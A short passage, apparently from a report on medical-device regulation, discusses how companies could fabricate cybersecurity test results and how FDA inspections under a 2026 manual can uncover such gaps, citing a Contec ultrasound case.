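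A company could fabricate a penetration test in a security report, just as a laboratory can fabricate guinea pig data. A copied security report might also be harder to spot than a copied laboratory report because it contains fewer numbers to compare. Asking for the outside firm's original report makes such fraud harder, but it does not help if that firm is careless or dishonest.

Inspections can narrow the gap between what a company writes and what it does. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, reports that the FDA's new inspection manual, in effect since 2 February 2026, has a section on cybersecurity. Inspectors can ask for the raw test results and talk to the people who produced them. In this way, the FDA learned in June 2025 that Contec's security report on an ultrasound system had left out tests the company's own plan required. The agency had cleared Contec's patient monitor 14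 years earlier.
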